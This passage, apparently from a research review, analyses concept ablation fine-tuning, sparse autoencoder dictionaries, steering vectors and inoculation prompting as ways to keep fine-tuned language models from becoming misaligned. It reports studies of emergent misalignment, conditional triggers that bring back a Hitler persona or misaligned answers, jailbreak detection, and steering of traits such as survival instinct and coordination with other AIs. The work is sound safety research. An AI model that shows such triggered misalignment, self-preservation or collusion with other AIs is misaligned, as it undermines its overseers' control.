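The earliest vectors had a cosine of only about 0.3 with the vectors from the end of pretraining. That is enough for steering, because a push along the old vector still moves the activation 0.3 times as far along the new one, and a larger push can make up the difference. Ablation can't be scaled up this way, and projecting out the old vector would remove only 0.3² = 9% of the new one's squared length. A successful steering test therefore doesn't show that an old direction is good enough for ablation.

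Most fine-tuning changes a model far less than pretraining does, and Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that vectors from neighbouring checkpoints were much more alike than those from checkpoints further apart. Noise in the estimates may also have lowered the cosine. This suggests that a trait's direction would usually survive a short fine-tuning run. But the training they studied didn't block the direction, so it didn't push the model to express the trait along another one.

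### Finding side effects by comparing models

Changes in features can also reveal what training did to the model. A crosscoder is an autoencoder that learns one dictionary for two models at once. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, use crosscoders to trace how concepts shift or emerge during fine-tuning. Each feature has one strength zᵢ but two decoder directions, dᵢ for the original model and dᵢ′ for the trained one:

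ĥ = Σᵢ zᵢ dᵢ and ĥ′ = Σᵢ zᵢ dᵢ′

Training has strengthened the feature if dᵢ′ is longer than dᵢ, and rotated it if the two point in different directions. However, the method's pressure towards sparsity can produce features that falsely appear to belong to only one of the models.

Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving Your MNEME*, used crosscoders to predict the side effects of fine-tuning without access to the fine-tuning data. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on about 200 million tokens of general text, picked out the features that had become stronger or weaker, and had a language model label them. For three models that had unlearned hazardous knowledge through RMU, they compared the labels with the school and university subjects in which the models had become worse. The predictions were 92–98% accurate, compared with 47% for random guesses.

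The evidence is weaker for emergent misalignment, the side effect most relevant to concept ablation fine-tuning. On a version of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B fine-tuned on insecure code, the method's accuracy and recall were both 68.2% and its precision was 100%. This combination is possible only if the test contained no negative cases, so a method that flagged everything would have scored 100%. In another test, on a model whose safety had declined after harmless instruction training, GPT-4o guessed the side effects slightly better without examining the model's features (94.1% compared with 92.9%).

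The apparent side effects of fine-tuning also depend on the dictionary's size. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) classified the features that fine-tuning had disrupted and counted those that seemed incidental to the task. When the model learned to call software tools, incidental features made up 42.5% of the disrupted features at layer 22 with a dictionary of 16,000 features, 26.0% with 65,000 and 12.0% with 262,000. The model and its training were the same each time, so some of the apparent side effects in the small dictionary probably came from features that mixed several concepts.

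A comparison of this kind would be useful after concept ablation fine-tuning, once the ablation is off, because it can suggest abilities that nobody had thought to test. Kassem and colleagues caution that their evidence is correlational and that a comparison on general text may miss rare or specialised changes.

### Refitting the dictionary or holding the model still

The most direct remedy for an outdated dictionary is to train it further on the changed model's activations. Kissane and colleagues adapted their Mistral dictionary this way with 5 million tokens, compared with 800 million for training one from scratch, and got similar reconstruction quality. They didn't check whether the adapted features were as easy to interpret.

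Better reconstruction may not bring the old features back. Gupte and colleagues refitted their dictionaries after each generation of training, which removed most of the extra reconstruction error. In Pythia-160M, a classifier using the whole dictionary then did about as well as in the control, but one using only the few most useful features still did worse. The information remained but had spread across more features. In Gemma-2-2B, refitting largely fixed this problem, though ablation test results were mixed.

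The simplified autoencoder shows how this can happen. Let W be a matrix whose columns are its directions, and let Q be any rotation of those directions among themselves. The new directions WQ give the projection

(WQ)(WQ)ᵀ = WQQᵀWᵀ = WWᵀ

so reconstruction is exactly the same, even if a concept that used to occupy one feature now occupies ten. A sparse autoencoder has less freedom than this, but the argument explains why people would have to choose the features again after each refit, with all the difficulties of ranking and labelling.

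Each refit has drawbacks beyond the tokens it requires, because the new directions must either replace the ones already removed or be added to them. Replacing the old directions lets training use them again, while adding to them may increase collateral damage with every refit.

A second remedy is to train the dictionary on the model both before and after fine-tuning, as a crosscoder does, or on all the checkpoints, as Du and colleagues did. The features then cover what fine-tuning adds, and each feature number keeps its meaning as a direction throughout fine-tuning. But this requires an ordinary fine-tuning run to produce the changed model, then a second run with the ablation. The ablation blocks the path the first run took, so the second run will take a different one, and the dictionary may still lack the directions the model uses instead.

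The third remedy limits how far the model can move. Morelli and colleagues tried two penalties during the fine-tuning of CLIP and compared them with averaging the weights of the original and fine-tuned models. The simpler penalty is the squared length of the change in the activation, ‖h′ − h‖², where h comes from the original model and h′ from the one in training. The other uses the dictionary. Its first term is

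‖(h′ − h) − D(z′ − z)‖² = ‖e′ − e‖²

The two sides are equal because Dz and Dz′ are the reconstructions, apart from any bias. The term therefore discourages training from changing the reconstruction error, and so would make it harder for the model to learn something the dictionary can't represent. A second term penalises the activation of features that were inactive in the original model.

| Training method | Variance unexplained | Original features kept | ImageNet accuracy | Average accuracy on four altered test sets |
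|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.22 | 100% | 68.3% | 59.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1.28 | 19% | 81.3% | 59.1% |
| Averaging the weights | 0.65 | 43% | 81.7% | 64.4% |
| Penalty on the change in activation | 0.23 | 67% | 82.8% | 64.5% |
| Penalty using the dictionary | 0.25 | 78% | 82.9% | 64.6% |

Both penalties kept the dictionary almost as accurate as it was before training, and the model still learned the task slightly better than with ordinary fine-tuning. But under the simpler penalty, a third of the original features changed even though the unexplained variance stayed almost the same, so low error again did not guarantee stable features. The dictionary-based penalty preserved more of the original features but barely improved accuracy.

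The main extra computation is running the original model alongside the new one on every batch. A penalty could also stop a model from learning a task that requires large changes, though that didn't happen on ImageNet. In concept ablation, a trait that shows up on few tokens adds little to the average penalty, so the model could still learn it along a direction outside the ablated set. Morelli and colleagues penalised only the final activation of an image model and didn't ablate any features, so their results show that a dictionary can stay accurate during training, but not that an ablation based on it would keep working.

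## Do methods that need no dictionary avoid these limits?

Someone who already knows which trait to prevent can compute a direction from examples instead of using a sparse autoencoder. This avoids the problems of missing features, split features and wrong labels. But the model may still use the concept for behavior worth keeping, and training can still produce the trait through mechanisms the edit doesn't block. The computed direction also captures anything else that distinguishes the examples.

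### Getting a direction from examples

Persona vectors come from the simplest method, difference in means, which subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average with it:

v = h̄⁺ − h̄⁻

Writing each activation as its bias, feature contributions and reconstruction error shows how v relates to a dictionary:

v = Σᵢ (z̄ᵢ⁺ − z̄ᵢ⁻) dᵢ + (ē⁺ − ē⁻)

The vector includes every feature, labelled or not, whose average strength differs between the two groups. It also includes the part of the difference that the dictionary fails to reconstruct.

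It therefore handles splits well. In the earlier example, one feature carried a concept in 70% of its contexts and another carried it in the other 30%. If the examples contain the contexts in those proportions, then v = 0.7d₁ + 0.3d₂. Projecting out v leaves 7% of the concept's squared length in the first group of contexts and 38% in the second. The average is 16%, which matches the best possible single direction to the nearest percent. But if all the examples came from the first group, v would equal d₁, and projecting it out would leave 64% in the second group.

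Differences unrelated to the concept are harder to deal with. Suppose the examples with the trait also tend to be ruder, so that v = c + 0.5n, where c is the concept, n is rudeness, and the two are perpendicular unit vectors. Projecting out v removes only 80% of c's squared length, along with 20% of n's. A dictionary with a separate feature for each would let someone remove c alone.

A linear probe predicts that the concept is present when w·h plus a constant is positive. People can use w as the concept's direction, but the best direction for classifying a concept may be a poor one for removing it. If the activations in both groups are Gaussian with the same covariance matrix Σ, the best w is proportional to Σ⁻¹v. For example, let v be (1, 0), and let the two coordinates have variance 1 and correlation 0.8. Then w points along (1, −0.8), because subtracting the second coordinate cancels some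 of the noise in the first. Projecting out w leaves 39% of the squared length of v.

For a concept that needs several dimensions, people can collect many difference vectors and find their principal components, the few directions that account for most of the variation among them. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) applies this method to the changes that fine-tuning makes to activations on the training prompts. The components also captured much of the change on separate evaluation prompts. This approach doesn't require naming a trait in advance, but it does require fine-tuning the model first, and the components come without labels.

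Methods that compare examples also need a model that will produce those examples. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that the standard persona-vector procedure fails to extract a direction for some traits. In such cases, a vector from a related fine-tuned version of the model could be used instead.

### Projecting out a subspace during fine-tuning

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested something close to concept ablation fine-tuning without a dictionary. He had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct write answers under a neutral prompt, then ran the model over each answer twice, once after a description of the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a description of the same speaker as careful. Because the answer was identical in both runs, the difference between the activations could reflect only the description. For each of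 four subject areas, Nadaf kept the subspace spanned by the four directions that best summarised these differences. The four subspaces overlapped by 51% on average, compared with 0.08% for random ones.

Projecting out the subspace on every forward pass during fine-tuning reduced broadly misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%. Projecting out a random subspace of the same size changed nothing. Adding the persona directions to the original model at inference made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

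Nadaf also applied the projection to the weight gradients alone, and the rate stayed at about 27%. Grant and colleagues got a similar result for the evil vector. Both results suggest that an ablation has to act on the forward pass to work.

However, the projection also abolished the narrow behaviour that the fine-tuning was meant to teach. A model that learns nothing from harmful data won't become misaligned, so the fall to 0.0% is less impressive than it looks. The random subspace shows that removing arbitrary directions doesn't cause this loss. The model may need the reckless persona to give the narrow bad answers too, or the subspace may have been too broad, since the directions shared across subjects overlapped by 18% with a subspace for writing style. A better dictionary would help only in the second case, by allowing a narrower choice of directions.

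Nadaf worked alone and tested one model, but the experiment shows that an ablation can be highly effective against a trait and still fail as a way of learning the task, even when no dictionary error is involved.

### Side effects of preventative steering

Preventative steering with persona vectors can also cause unintended changes in behaviour. Tang and colleagues audited the method by fine-tuning three models on data showing either sycophancy or hallucination. During fine-tuning, they added the vector for that trait at one layer, at strengths from 0 to 3.

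One of the tests was HarmBench, which measures how often attempts to get harmful answers succeed. The table shows attack success at the lowest and highest strengths, and the trait score at the highest.

| Vector and model | Attack success at 0 | Attack success at 3 | Trait score at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination, Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Hallucination, Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
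| Hallucination, Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |
| Sycophancy, Llama-3.1-8B | 8.2% | 11.9% | 27.9% |
| Sycophancy, Qwen2.5-7B | 20% | 14% | 59.8% |
| Sycophancy, Qwen2.5-14B | 48% | 48% | 76.4% |

The hallucination vector changed refusals much more than it changed hallucination. Most of the fall in attack success happened at strengths up to 1.25, where every model still scored above 96% for hallucination. In Llama, attack success reached a low of 14.5% at a strength of 2.25 and rose at higher strengths.

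This side effect made the models safer, but its cause is unclear. Fine-tuning on the hallucination data seems to have weakened refusals by itself. Without steering, attacks on Llama succeeded 61% of the time after training on that data, compared with 8% after training on the sycophancy data. The vector may have prevented some of this damage rather than adding new protection. Tang and colleagues did not compare it with a random vector of the same length, which would have shown whether its direction mattered.

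The sycophancy vector had mostly small effects, and the safety tests gave conflicting results. In Llama, HarmBench attacks succeeded more often, but compliance with the unsafe prompts in XSTest fell from 8.5% to about 6.5%. In the larger Qwen model, the HarmBench success rate ended where it began, but XSTest compliance rose from 42% to 59%.

These changes barely showed in MMLU scores, which ranged from 69.6% to 70.3% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 58.0% to 62.9% for Llama and from 74.7% to 76.2% for Qwen2.5-14B. Tang and colleagues report that scores varied by at most 2.1 points within any one series of strengths. The Llama range is wider, possibly because it covers both traits. Chen and Arditi's fact-learning test, whose results favoured preventative steering, would also not have detected the changes in refusal because it measured only what the models knew.

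Each result comes from a single training run, so the small sycophancy effects could be noise. The hallucination effects are unlikely to be noise, since they were large and appeared in all three models. They are good evidence that training with a vector computed directly from examples can have large side effects.

### Detecting a concept and controlling it

Probes can also do better than features at detecting a concept. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) compared the two at detecting harmful requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They trained the detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources. The harmful prompts included jailbreaks, which are worded to get past a model's refusals, and the test used jailbreaks that were absent from training.

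The team scored each detector by the chance that it would rank a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. A linear probe on the activation at layer 20 scored about 0.999 on the new prompts. The best single SAE feature did worse, even after the team trained the autoencoder further on chat data. Detectors that combined five or more features nearly matched the probe on familiar prompts but generalized less well to the new ones. The team had expected them to generalize better, because they thought a few meaningful features would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

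Reconstruction error accounts for some of the gap. When the researchers trained a probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the activation, its score fell by 0.002 on familiar prompts and 0.048 on new ones. They concluded that their dictionaries had not found the concept needed for this task, and became less enthusiastic about SAE research. They also cited disappointing results elsewhere, including SAE-based unlearning.

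Sam Marks, who co-wrote *Sparse Feature Circuits*, objected that the experiment doesn't test whether a dictionary represents concepts well. He argued that even with a perfect dictionary, a classifier restricted to a few features might not generalise better than an ordinary probe. The researchers themselves came to doubt that an ideal autoencoder should do better in such a comparison.

Success at detection also poorly predicts success at ablation, as Guo and colleagues found with linear probes. Harmful-intent detection tests classification rather than control, so a dictionary's failure at it is only weak evidence that its features would work poorly in concept ablation fine-tuning.

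### Finding what nobody thought to look for

A dictionary also helped the DeepMind team find a flaw in its data. One of the features that best separated the original harmful and harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a detector could have scored well without learning anything about harm. The team removed this and similar differences before comparing the methods, which probably helped the linear probe as well. Smith and colleagues note that other researchers found such flaws without a dictionary, by reading the texts a probe scored highest.

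Fine-tuning may cause an unwanted change that nobody has named. Vetter and colleagues found that 7% to 27% of features changed in strength on average, depending on the model and layer. After training on harmful advice, features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play became stronger, while those for refusal, responding to a crisis and empathetic language became weaker. Someone who had computed only an "evil" vector would have had no reason to check how the model responds to a person in crisis. Principal components might include that change, but someone would still have to work out what each component represents.

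A dictionary could also help with a known concept if the available data can't isolate it. In the experiment on professors and nurses, gender perfectly predicted profession in the training data, so a difference in means would have mixed the two. Marks and colleagues could still pick out gender features because their dictionary came from general text. Marks thinks more of interpretability's value lies in solving this kind of problem than in discovering unexpected concepts. He acknowledges that deleting gendered words also works well in this experiment, which makes him less confident that the dictionary method will succeed on harder ones.

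Another participant in the discussion doubted that such cases would arise often, since people could put the effort into creating better data instead. That seems right for traits like sycophancy, because a language model can generate contrasting examples of a named trait fairly easily. The case for a dictionary is therefore strongest when nobody knows which trait to name.

### Using a dictionary to refine a direction

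The two approaches can be combined. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, start from contrasting examples and use a dictionary to remove irrelevant differences. They keep only the k features whose average strengths differ most between the groups, then add the reconstruction error back. For difference in means, the cleaned vector is

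v = Σᵢ∈S (z̄ᵢ⁺ − z̄ᵢ⁻) dᵢ + (ē⁺ − ē⁻)

where S is the set of chosen features. Any part of the concept that the dictionary misses therefore stays in the vector, as does any noise in the error.

Zhao and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B at inference, using a dictionary of 131,072 features and four values of k from 1,000 to 10,000. They define success rate as the increase in the share of answers that show the intended behaviour. The table gives their results for difference in means, along with an average over the four values of k that was calculated for this report.

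| Trait | Ordinary vector | Cleaned, best k | Cleaned, average over k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 38% | 46% | 40.5% |
| Refusal | 34% | 32% | 29% |
| Sycophancy | 16% | 26% | 22.5% |
| Survival instinct | 14% | 22% | 19% |
| Preference for immediate reward | 2% | 10% | 6% |
| Accepting correction | 14% | 18% | 13.5% |

The best cleaned vector beat the ordinary one for five of the six traits. But each test used only 50 prompts, so one answer changes the success rate by two percentage points, and choosing the best of four values of k afterwards makes the method look better than it is. Averaged over all traits and values of k, cleaning raised the success rate from 19.7% to 21.8%, but for linear probes it lowered the rate from 17.3% to 14.1%. These results suggest that a dictionary can improve a direction, but they don't show that it does so reliably.

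A closer comparison comes from image generation. In *Counterfactual Feature Steering for Adjacency-Preserving Identity Unlearning*, Shivam, Adjeroh and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Stable Diffusion 1.4 from depicting a named celebrity while preserving its ability to depict similar celebrities. At inference, their method edits the part of the model that processes the prompt.

They first choose 48 features that respond strongly to prompts naming the celebrity and weakly to other prompts. The difference between these features' average strengths on the two groups of prompts gives a direction in feature space. For each token, the method measures how far the feature strengths lie along that direction and removes any excess over the average for other prompts. Tokens with no excess stay unchanged. The decoder then converts the change in feature strengths into an edit to the original activation,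 which preserves the reconstruction error.

Shivam and colleagues compared this with the same kind of projection applied directly to the activations, using the same prompts, people and strengths.

| Measure | Using SAE features | Using activations directly |
|---|---|---|
| Removal of the target (higher is better) | 0.387 | 0.399 |
| Change to other images (lower is better) | 0.0065 | 0.0078 |
| Overall score (higher is better) | 0.381 | 0.391 |
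| Similarity kept in related people's faces (higher is better) | 0.848 | 0.722 |

The autoencoder made the edit more selective, particularly for the faces of related people, but removed slightly less of the target. The direct method has the higher overall score because that score subtracts the change to other images from the removal of the target, and the changes are tiny by comparison. Someone who cares mainly about preserving other images would still choose the autoencoder. The autoencoder was trained on the same collection of celebrity prompts, so a general-purpose dictionary might do worse.

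Both studies concern inference, and the slightly weaker removal could matter more during fine-tuning.

### Prevention without searching for a direction

One method that needs no dictionary is early stopping, which ends fine-tuning after the model has learned the task but before it becomes misaligned. In five of the seven insecure-code runs that produced misalignment, Schreiber and Goldstein could stop before it appeared and keep at least 90% of the improvement on the task. They counted a checkpoint as safe if it was not significantly more misaligned than a model trained on secure code, so a small amount of misalignment could have remained.

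Early stopping worked much less well for reckless medical advice. All 12 models became misaligned, on average after making only 38.6% of their progress on the task. Stopping earlier never prevented the misalignment while keeping 90% of the task performance. Schreiber and Goldstein attribute this to the overlap between bad medical advice and the harms their test measures. Nadaf's projection had a similar problem, since preventing the broad misalignment there also lost the narrow behaviour.

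Inoculation prompting adds an instruction during fine-tuning that asks for the unwanted behaviour, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant." People then use the model without that instruction. It resembles preventative steering because the prompt supplies the trait, so fine-tuning shifts the weights less towards producing it unprompted. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, the method reduced misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini from about 20% to about 3% in the original work.

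The behaviour can come back when a prompt resembles the training instruction. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data that led it to claim to be Hitler in 31% of answers about its name. Including an instruction to "adopt an unexpected character" when role-playing during training reduced this rate to 1% or less in seven of ten runs. Putting the instruction back raised it to nearly 100%, and even telling the model never to adopt unexpected characters could bring the persona back.

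Dubiński and colleagues also found that it helps to train on answers the model wrote itself. In an experiment with deliberately false trivia answers, repeating the training instruction produced misalignment in about 12% of GPT-4.1's answers when it had written its own training data, and about 22% when another model had written it. With self-written data, harmless and opposite instructions produced no misalignment. Qwen3-32B did not show the same benefit. Including written reasoning in the training data also reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

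*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) includes a variant that uses an invented word in the training instruction, but related words still trigger misalignment. On questions outside the training domain, misalignment rose from 17% to between 27% and 37% when the prompt mentioned a quarantine, a sandbox or a simulation. Before the harmful fine-tuning, the same prompts produced 2% misalignment.

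Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, studied what makes a prompt trigger misaligned answers. Their inoculated Qwen2.5-7B models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the training instruction. That instruction asks for malice directly, so the increase isn't all due to fine-tuning. For each prompt, they compared the model's activation just before it answered with the average activation during inoculated training. This similarity had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the rate of misalignment, compared with 0.67 for similarity in the meaning of the text. They chose the layer where the correlation was highest, which may overstate it.

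This raises a possible problem for preventative steering. A model trained with a vector present might also show the trait whenever a prompt produces similar activations. Kwon and colleagues did not test this, and their evidence is correlational, but the possibility is a good reason to test steered models with prompts that resemble the training data or ask for the trait.

The last alternative is to decide in advance where a concept will go. Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, add a term to the loss that pulls labelled examples of a concept towards a fixed direction v:

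anchor loss = 1 − ẑ·v

Here ẑ is the network's internal representation, scaled to length one. They tested the method on small networks that reproduce colours, anchoring "red" with labels on fewer than 0.1% of the training examples. Projecting out the anchored direction at inference raised the error for red from 0.00 to 0.28, while the errors for the other six reported colours stayed at 0.00.

At first, deleting the weights for that dimension was less selective because it also disrupted cyan. Fraser and Wielopolski solved this by adding a term that pushed other colours out of the dimension during training. The reported networks were the most selective of the best performers among 60 training runs, and their representations had only four or five dimensions.

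If anchoring worked in a language model, nobody would need to search for the concept or interpret a feature. But anchoring would require changing how the model represents the concept during training, and no one has shown that it works for anything as complex as deception. Deception is much harder to label than the colour red, and the anchor loss doesn't stop a model from also representing deception along a second direction.

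## How far does dictionary quality bound what these methods can achieve?

The limit a dictionary places on a projection is easy to calculate. The projection can remove only directions that the dictionary's features span, so those features determine how much of the concept remains and how much else is lost. It is less clear whether the same limit applies to what a model learns during fine-tuning, because nearly all the evidence, including every new experiment described below, comes from models whose weights stayed fixed.

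### The trade between leakage and damage

Let c be the concept's direction and g the direction of something worth keeping, both of length one. Suppose we remove perpendicular unit directions v₁, v₂, … one at a time. Because they are perpendicular, their squared overlaps simply add up:

leakage = 1 − Σᵢ (vᵢ·c)²

collateral damage = Σᵢ (vᵢ·g)²

A square can't be negative. Each new direction therefore lowers the leakage or leaves it unchanged, and raises the damage or leaves it unchanged.

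Suppose v₁ has an overlap of 0.9 with the concept and 0.3 with the wanted direction, while v₂ has overlaps of 0.3 and 0.4.

| Directions removed | Leakage | Collateral damage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 |
| v₁ | 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 | 0.09 |
| v₁ and v₂ | 0.19 − 0.09 = 0.10 | 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25 |

Removing v₁ is a good trade-off because it removes 81% of the concept's squared length and only 9% of the wanted direction's. Removing v₂ as well removes another 9% of the concept's squared length and 16% of the wanted direction's, which is worthwhile only if the rest of the concept matters much more than the wanted skill.

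Real features are seldom perpendicular, so a second feature contributes only the part that doesn't overlap with the first. Projection completely removes the direction of that part, however small the part is. Suppose d₁ equals the concept direction c, g is perpendicular to c, and d₂ is a near-duplicate of d₁, about 0.98c + 0.2g. Projecting out d₁ alone gives zero leakage and zero damage. Projecting out both features erases g entirely, because together they span c and g. Adding every feature that resembles the concept can therefore be destructive. It is safer to find the main directions of the group and leave out the weak ones.

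Even a perfect dictionary can't bring both numbers to zero if the concept and the wanted direction overlap. Let their dot product be ρ, which we take to be positive. Splitting each vector into the part that the projection removes and the part that it keeps gives

ρ ≤ √(1 − ℓ) √D + √ℓ √(1 − D)

where ℓ is the leakage and D the damage. If we write ℓ = sin²φ and D = sin²δ, the right-hand side is sin(φ + δ), so

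φ + δ ≥ arcsin ρ

For ρ = 0.3, the two angles must add up to at least 17.5 degrees. Removing the concept completely also removes 9% of the wanted direction, while sparing the wanted direction completely leaves 9% of the concept. An even compromise removes about 2.3% of the wanted direction and leaves about 2.3% of the concept. For ρ = 0.7, both figures rise to about 14%, and no dictionary can improve on that compromise with a projection that acts on every token. An edit that acts only in some contexts can avoid this limit if the two directions matter in different contexts.

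### Why this is not a bound on training outcomes

These formulas describe only the edit, so what the model learns can be better or worse than they predict. Training can amplify a small leakage, but even a large one may do no harm if the intended solution is easier to learn (see the section on fine-tuning). The damage from the edit can also change as the weights adapt.

Avoiding the dictionary doesn't guarantee a good outcome either, since Nadaf's projection blocked the narrow behaviour along with the misalignment. We therefore can't use a leakage of 0.19 to predict the amount of the trait. Better dictionaries may still give better results on average.

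### Do better dictionaries steer better?

The largest test of that claim concerns steering at inference. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 autoencoders across three models, five designs and six levels of sparsity. Each dictionary had about 16,000 features.

They gave each dictionary two scores. For interpretability, a language model wrote a description of a feature from example texts, then used the description to predict which other texts would activate the feature. For steering, they added the feature's direction while the steered model answered ordinary instructions. A judge model rated the answer on whether it expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes the score zero.

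The dictionaries' interpretability and steering scores were only weakly related. Kendall's τ_b, which ranges from −1 when two rankings disagree on every pair to 1 when they fully agree, was 0.298. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable of two dictionaries also steered better about 65% of the time. When Wang and colleagues compared only dictionaries of similar sparsity, the average τ_b fell to 0.165, with a confidence interval that included zero. The relationship was strongest for the sparsest dictionaries (0.54 at an L0 of about 50) and absent or slightly negative for the densest. Each sparsity group had only 15 dictionaries, so this trend is uncertain.

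They then kept only features with a large effect on the model's output. They amplified each feature and measured how much the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens rose or fell. The table compares this filter with the output score that Arad and colleagues proposed.

| Model | No filter | Filtered by output score | Filtered by change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.133 | 0.233 | 0.328 |
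| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.171 | 0.292 | 0.399 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.142 | 0.255 | 0.289 |

Their filter more than doubled the steering score in every model. They report an average improvement over the output score of 52.52%, but the scores in the table give improvements of 41%, 37% and 13%. The higher figure may be an average of the percentages for individual dictionaries. They also tried several subsets of features for each dictionary and kept the one that steered best, which probably inflates the result.

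They report that the link between interpretability and steering disappears after filtering, but their τ_b of −0.069 relates interpretability to each dictionary's percentage gain from filtering, not to its final score. A dictionary that already steered well has less room for a large percentage gain, so the result doesn't show that interpretability is irrelevant among the features that steer best.

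A further limitation, which matters more for ablation, is that the concepts in each test came from the dictionary's own features, so a missing concept could not lower a dictionary's score. Someone who wants to prevent deception starts with the concept, and the dictionary may not contain it.

Measures of reconstruction are no better at predicting how well steering works. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) compared 13 Gemma Scope dictionaries at one layer by using them to steer a model away from complying with jailbreaks at inference. Neither L0 nor the fraction of variance unexplained was consistently related to the balance between safety and usefulness. The paper's explanation is that a dictionary needs to contain directions useful for the task, which an average over all activations can't measure. According to the paper, a very poor reconstruction would probably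 still do harm, but none of the 13 dictionaries was that bad.

### Ablation tests and dictionary size

SAEBench's two ablation tests come closest to measuring leakage and collateral damage. One scores how well an ablation removes a spurious correlation, and the other scores how precise an intervention is. Karvonen and colleagues call the underlying properties completeness and isolation. A complete set of features has low leakage, and an isolated one does little collateral damage.

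Karvonen and colleagues ran the tests on more than 200 dictionaries and found that better reconstruction did not reliably improve the results. Increasing the dictionary size from about 4,000 to 65,000 features generally improved reconstruction and interpretability, but for most designs it made the removal of spurious correlations worse. This decline persisted when they varied the number of ablated features, so it did not happen only because 20 features are a smaller share of a larger dictionary. They suspect that feature splitting and absorption contributed, but all the dictionaries were trained on the same amount of text, so the larger ones may also have needed more training.

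Matryoshka dictionaries were the exception, since they generally improved with size despite slightly worse reconstruction. That advantage appeared in Gemma-2-2B but not in the much smaller Pythia-160M.

The best sparsity also depends on the purpose. A low L0 often helped interpretability, but dictionaries with an L0 above 400 did best on the precision test. People who choose the most interpretable dictionary may therefore get one that is worse at isolating concepts. Both tests use classifiers on stored activations, so they measure what information an ablation removes, not how it changes the language model's behaviour.

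### Do dictionaries find the true features?

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so it is hard to say how good any dictionary is. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* avoids this problem with artificial activations. The researchers generated 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and combined about 20 of them in each activation. They gave the autoencoders the correct dictionary size and L0.

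In the more realistic version, some directions occurred in about 6% of activations and others in only a few per million. All four designs explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, while TopK recovered 43%. The recovered directions were almost all common ones. This is a bad sign for removing unwanted traits, many of which are rare in the general text used to train dictionaries.

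Rarity can't be the whole explanation. In another version, every direction was equally common, and TopK recovered 99.9% of them, but the other three designs recovered almost none while still explaining about 67% of the variance. In one of those three designs, only three of the 3,200 true directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any feature, and even a similarity of 0.8 would give a leakage of 0.36.

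The percentages depend heavily on the artificial setup. On a separate benchmark with correlated directions, again at an L0 of 20, the average cosine between a true direction and its closest feature was 0.64 for TopK and 0.31 for Matryoshka. Matryoshka was the worst of the four designs on this benchmark, but it did best on the ablation tests with real Gemma activations. The researchers also found that TopK's advantage did not carry over to real models. We therefore can't tell which dictionary to use for ablation from how well each one recovers known directions from artificial data.

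### How much better than random?

The table compares fully trained and partly random dictionaries from the same study. The scores are for one dictionary design at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three training runs. The editing test measures whether one fact can be changed without changing related facts, for example whether the model can be made to place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French.

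| Dictionary | Variance explained | Classifying concepts with one feature | Editing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85.2% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept within a cosine of 0.8 of random ones | 78.5% | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 57.0% | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 47.5% | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The paper's claim that random baselines match trained dictionaries depends on which version is used and on the test. In editing, only the version in the second row matched the trained dictionary, and the version with directions fixed completely at random did clearly worse. At layer 19 of the same model, every version scored between 0.49 and 0.51 on editing, so the test could hardly distinguish good dictionaries from bad ones.

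The directions in the second row are also less random than they sound. A random vector in thousands of dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any given concept. A feature with a cosine of 0.8 to such a vector can therefore still have a cosine of about 0.6 with the concept, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Projecting out one such feature would leave 64% of the concept's squared length. If k features lean towards the concept in this way, and their random parts are perpendicular to one another, projecting out all of them gives

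leakage = 0.64 ÷ (0.64 + 0.36k)

This is 0.15 for ten features and 0.08 for twenty. A group can remove most of a concept even though no single feature in it represents the concept well. The editing test trains a mask to choose which feature strengths to change, and it may use many features at once. This could partly explain why the nearly random version did so well.

The calculation implies that successfully ablating a concept with a large group of features is weak evidence that any one of them represents the concept. It also implies that ablation may work even if the individual features are inaccurate, though it then removes more directions and may do more collateral damage.

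### When a model does not use what it represents

An edit can also fail even when the model clearly represents the relevant information. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 400 descriptions or messages from patients. Physicians had judged that 144 of these involved a hazard. A linear probe on the model's activations ranked a random hazardous case above a random harmless one 98.2% of the time, but the model's answers flagged only 65 of the 144 hazards.

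They then tried to correct the 79 missed cases at inference. One method held 20 SAE features at the average strengths they had when the model detected a hazard. Another added the difference between the average activations for detected and missed hazards.

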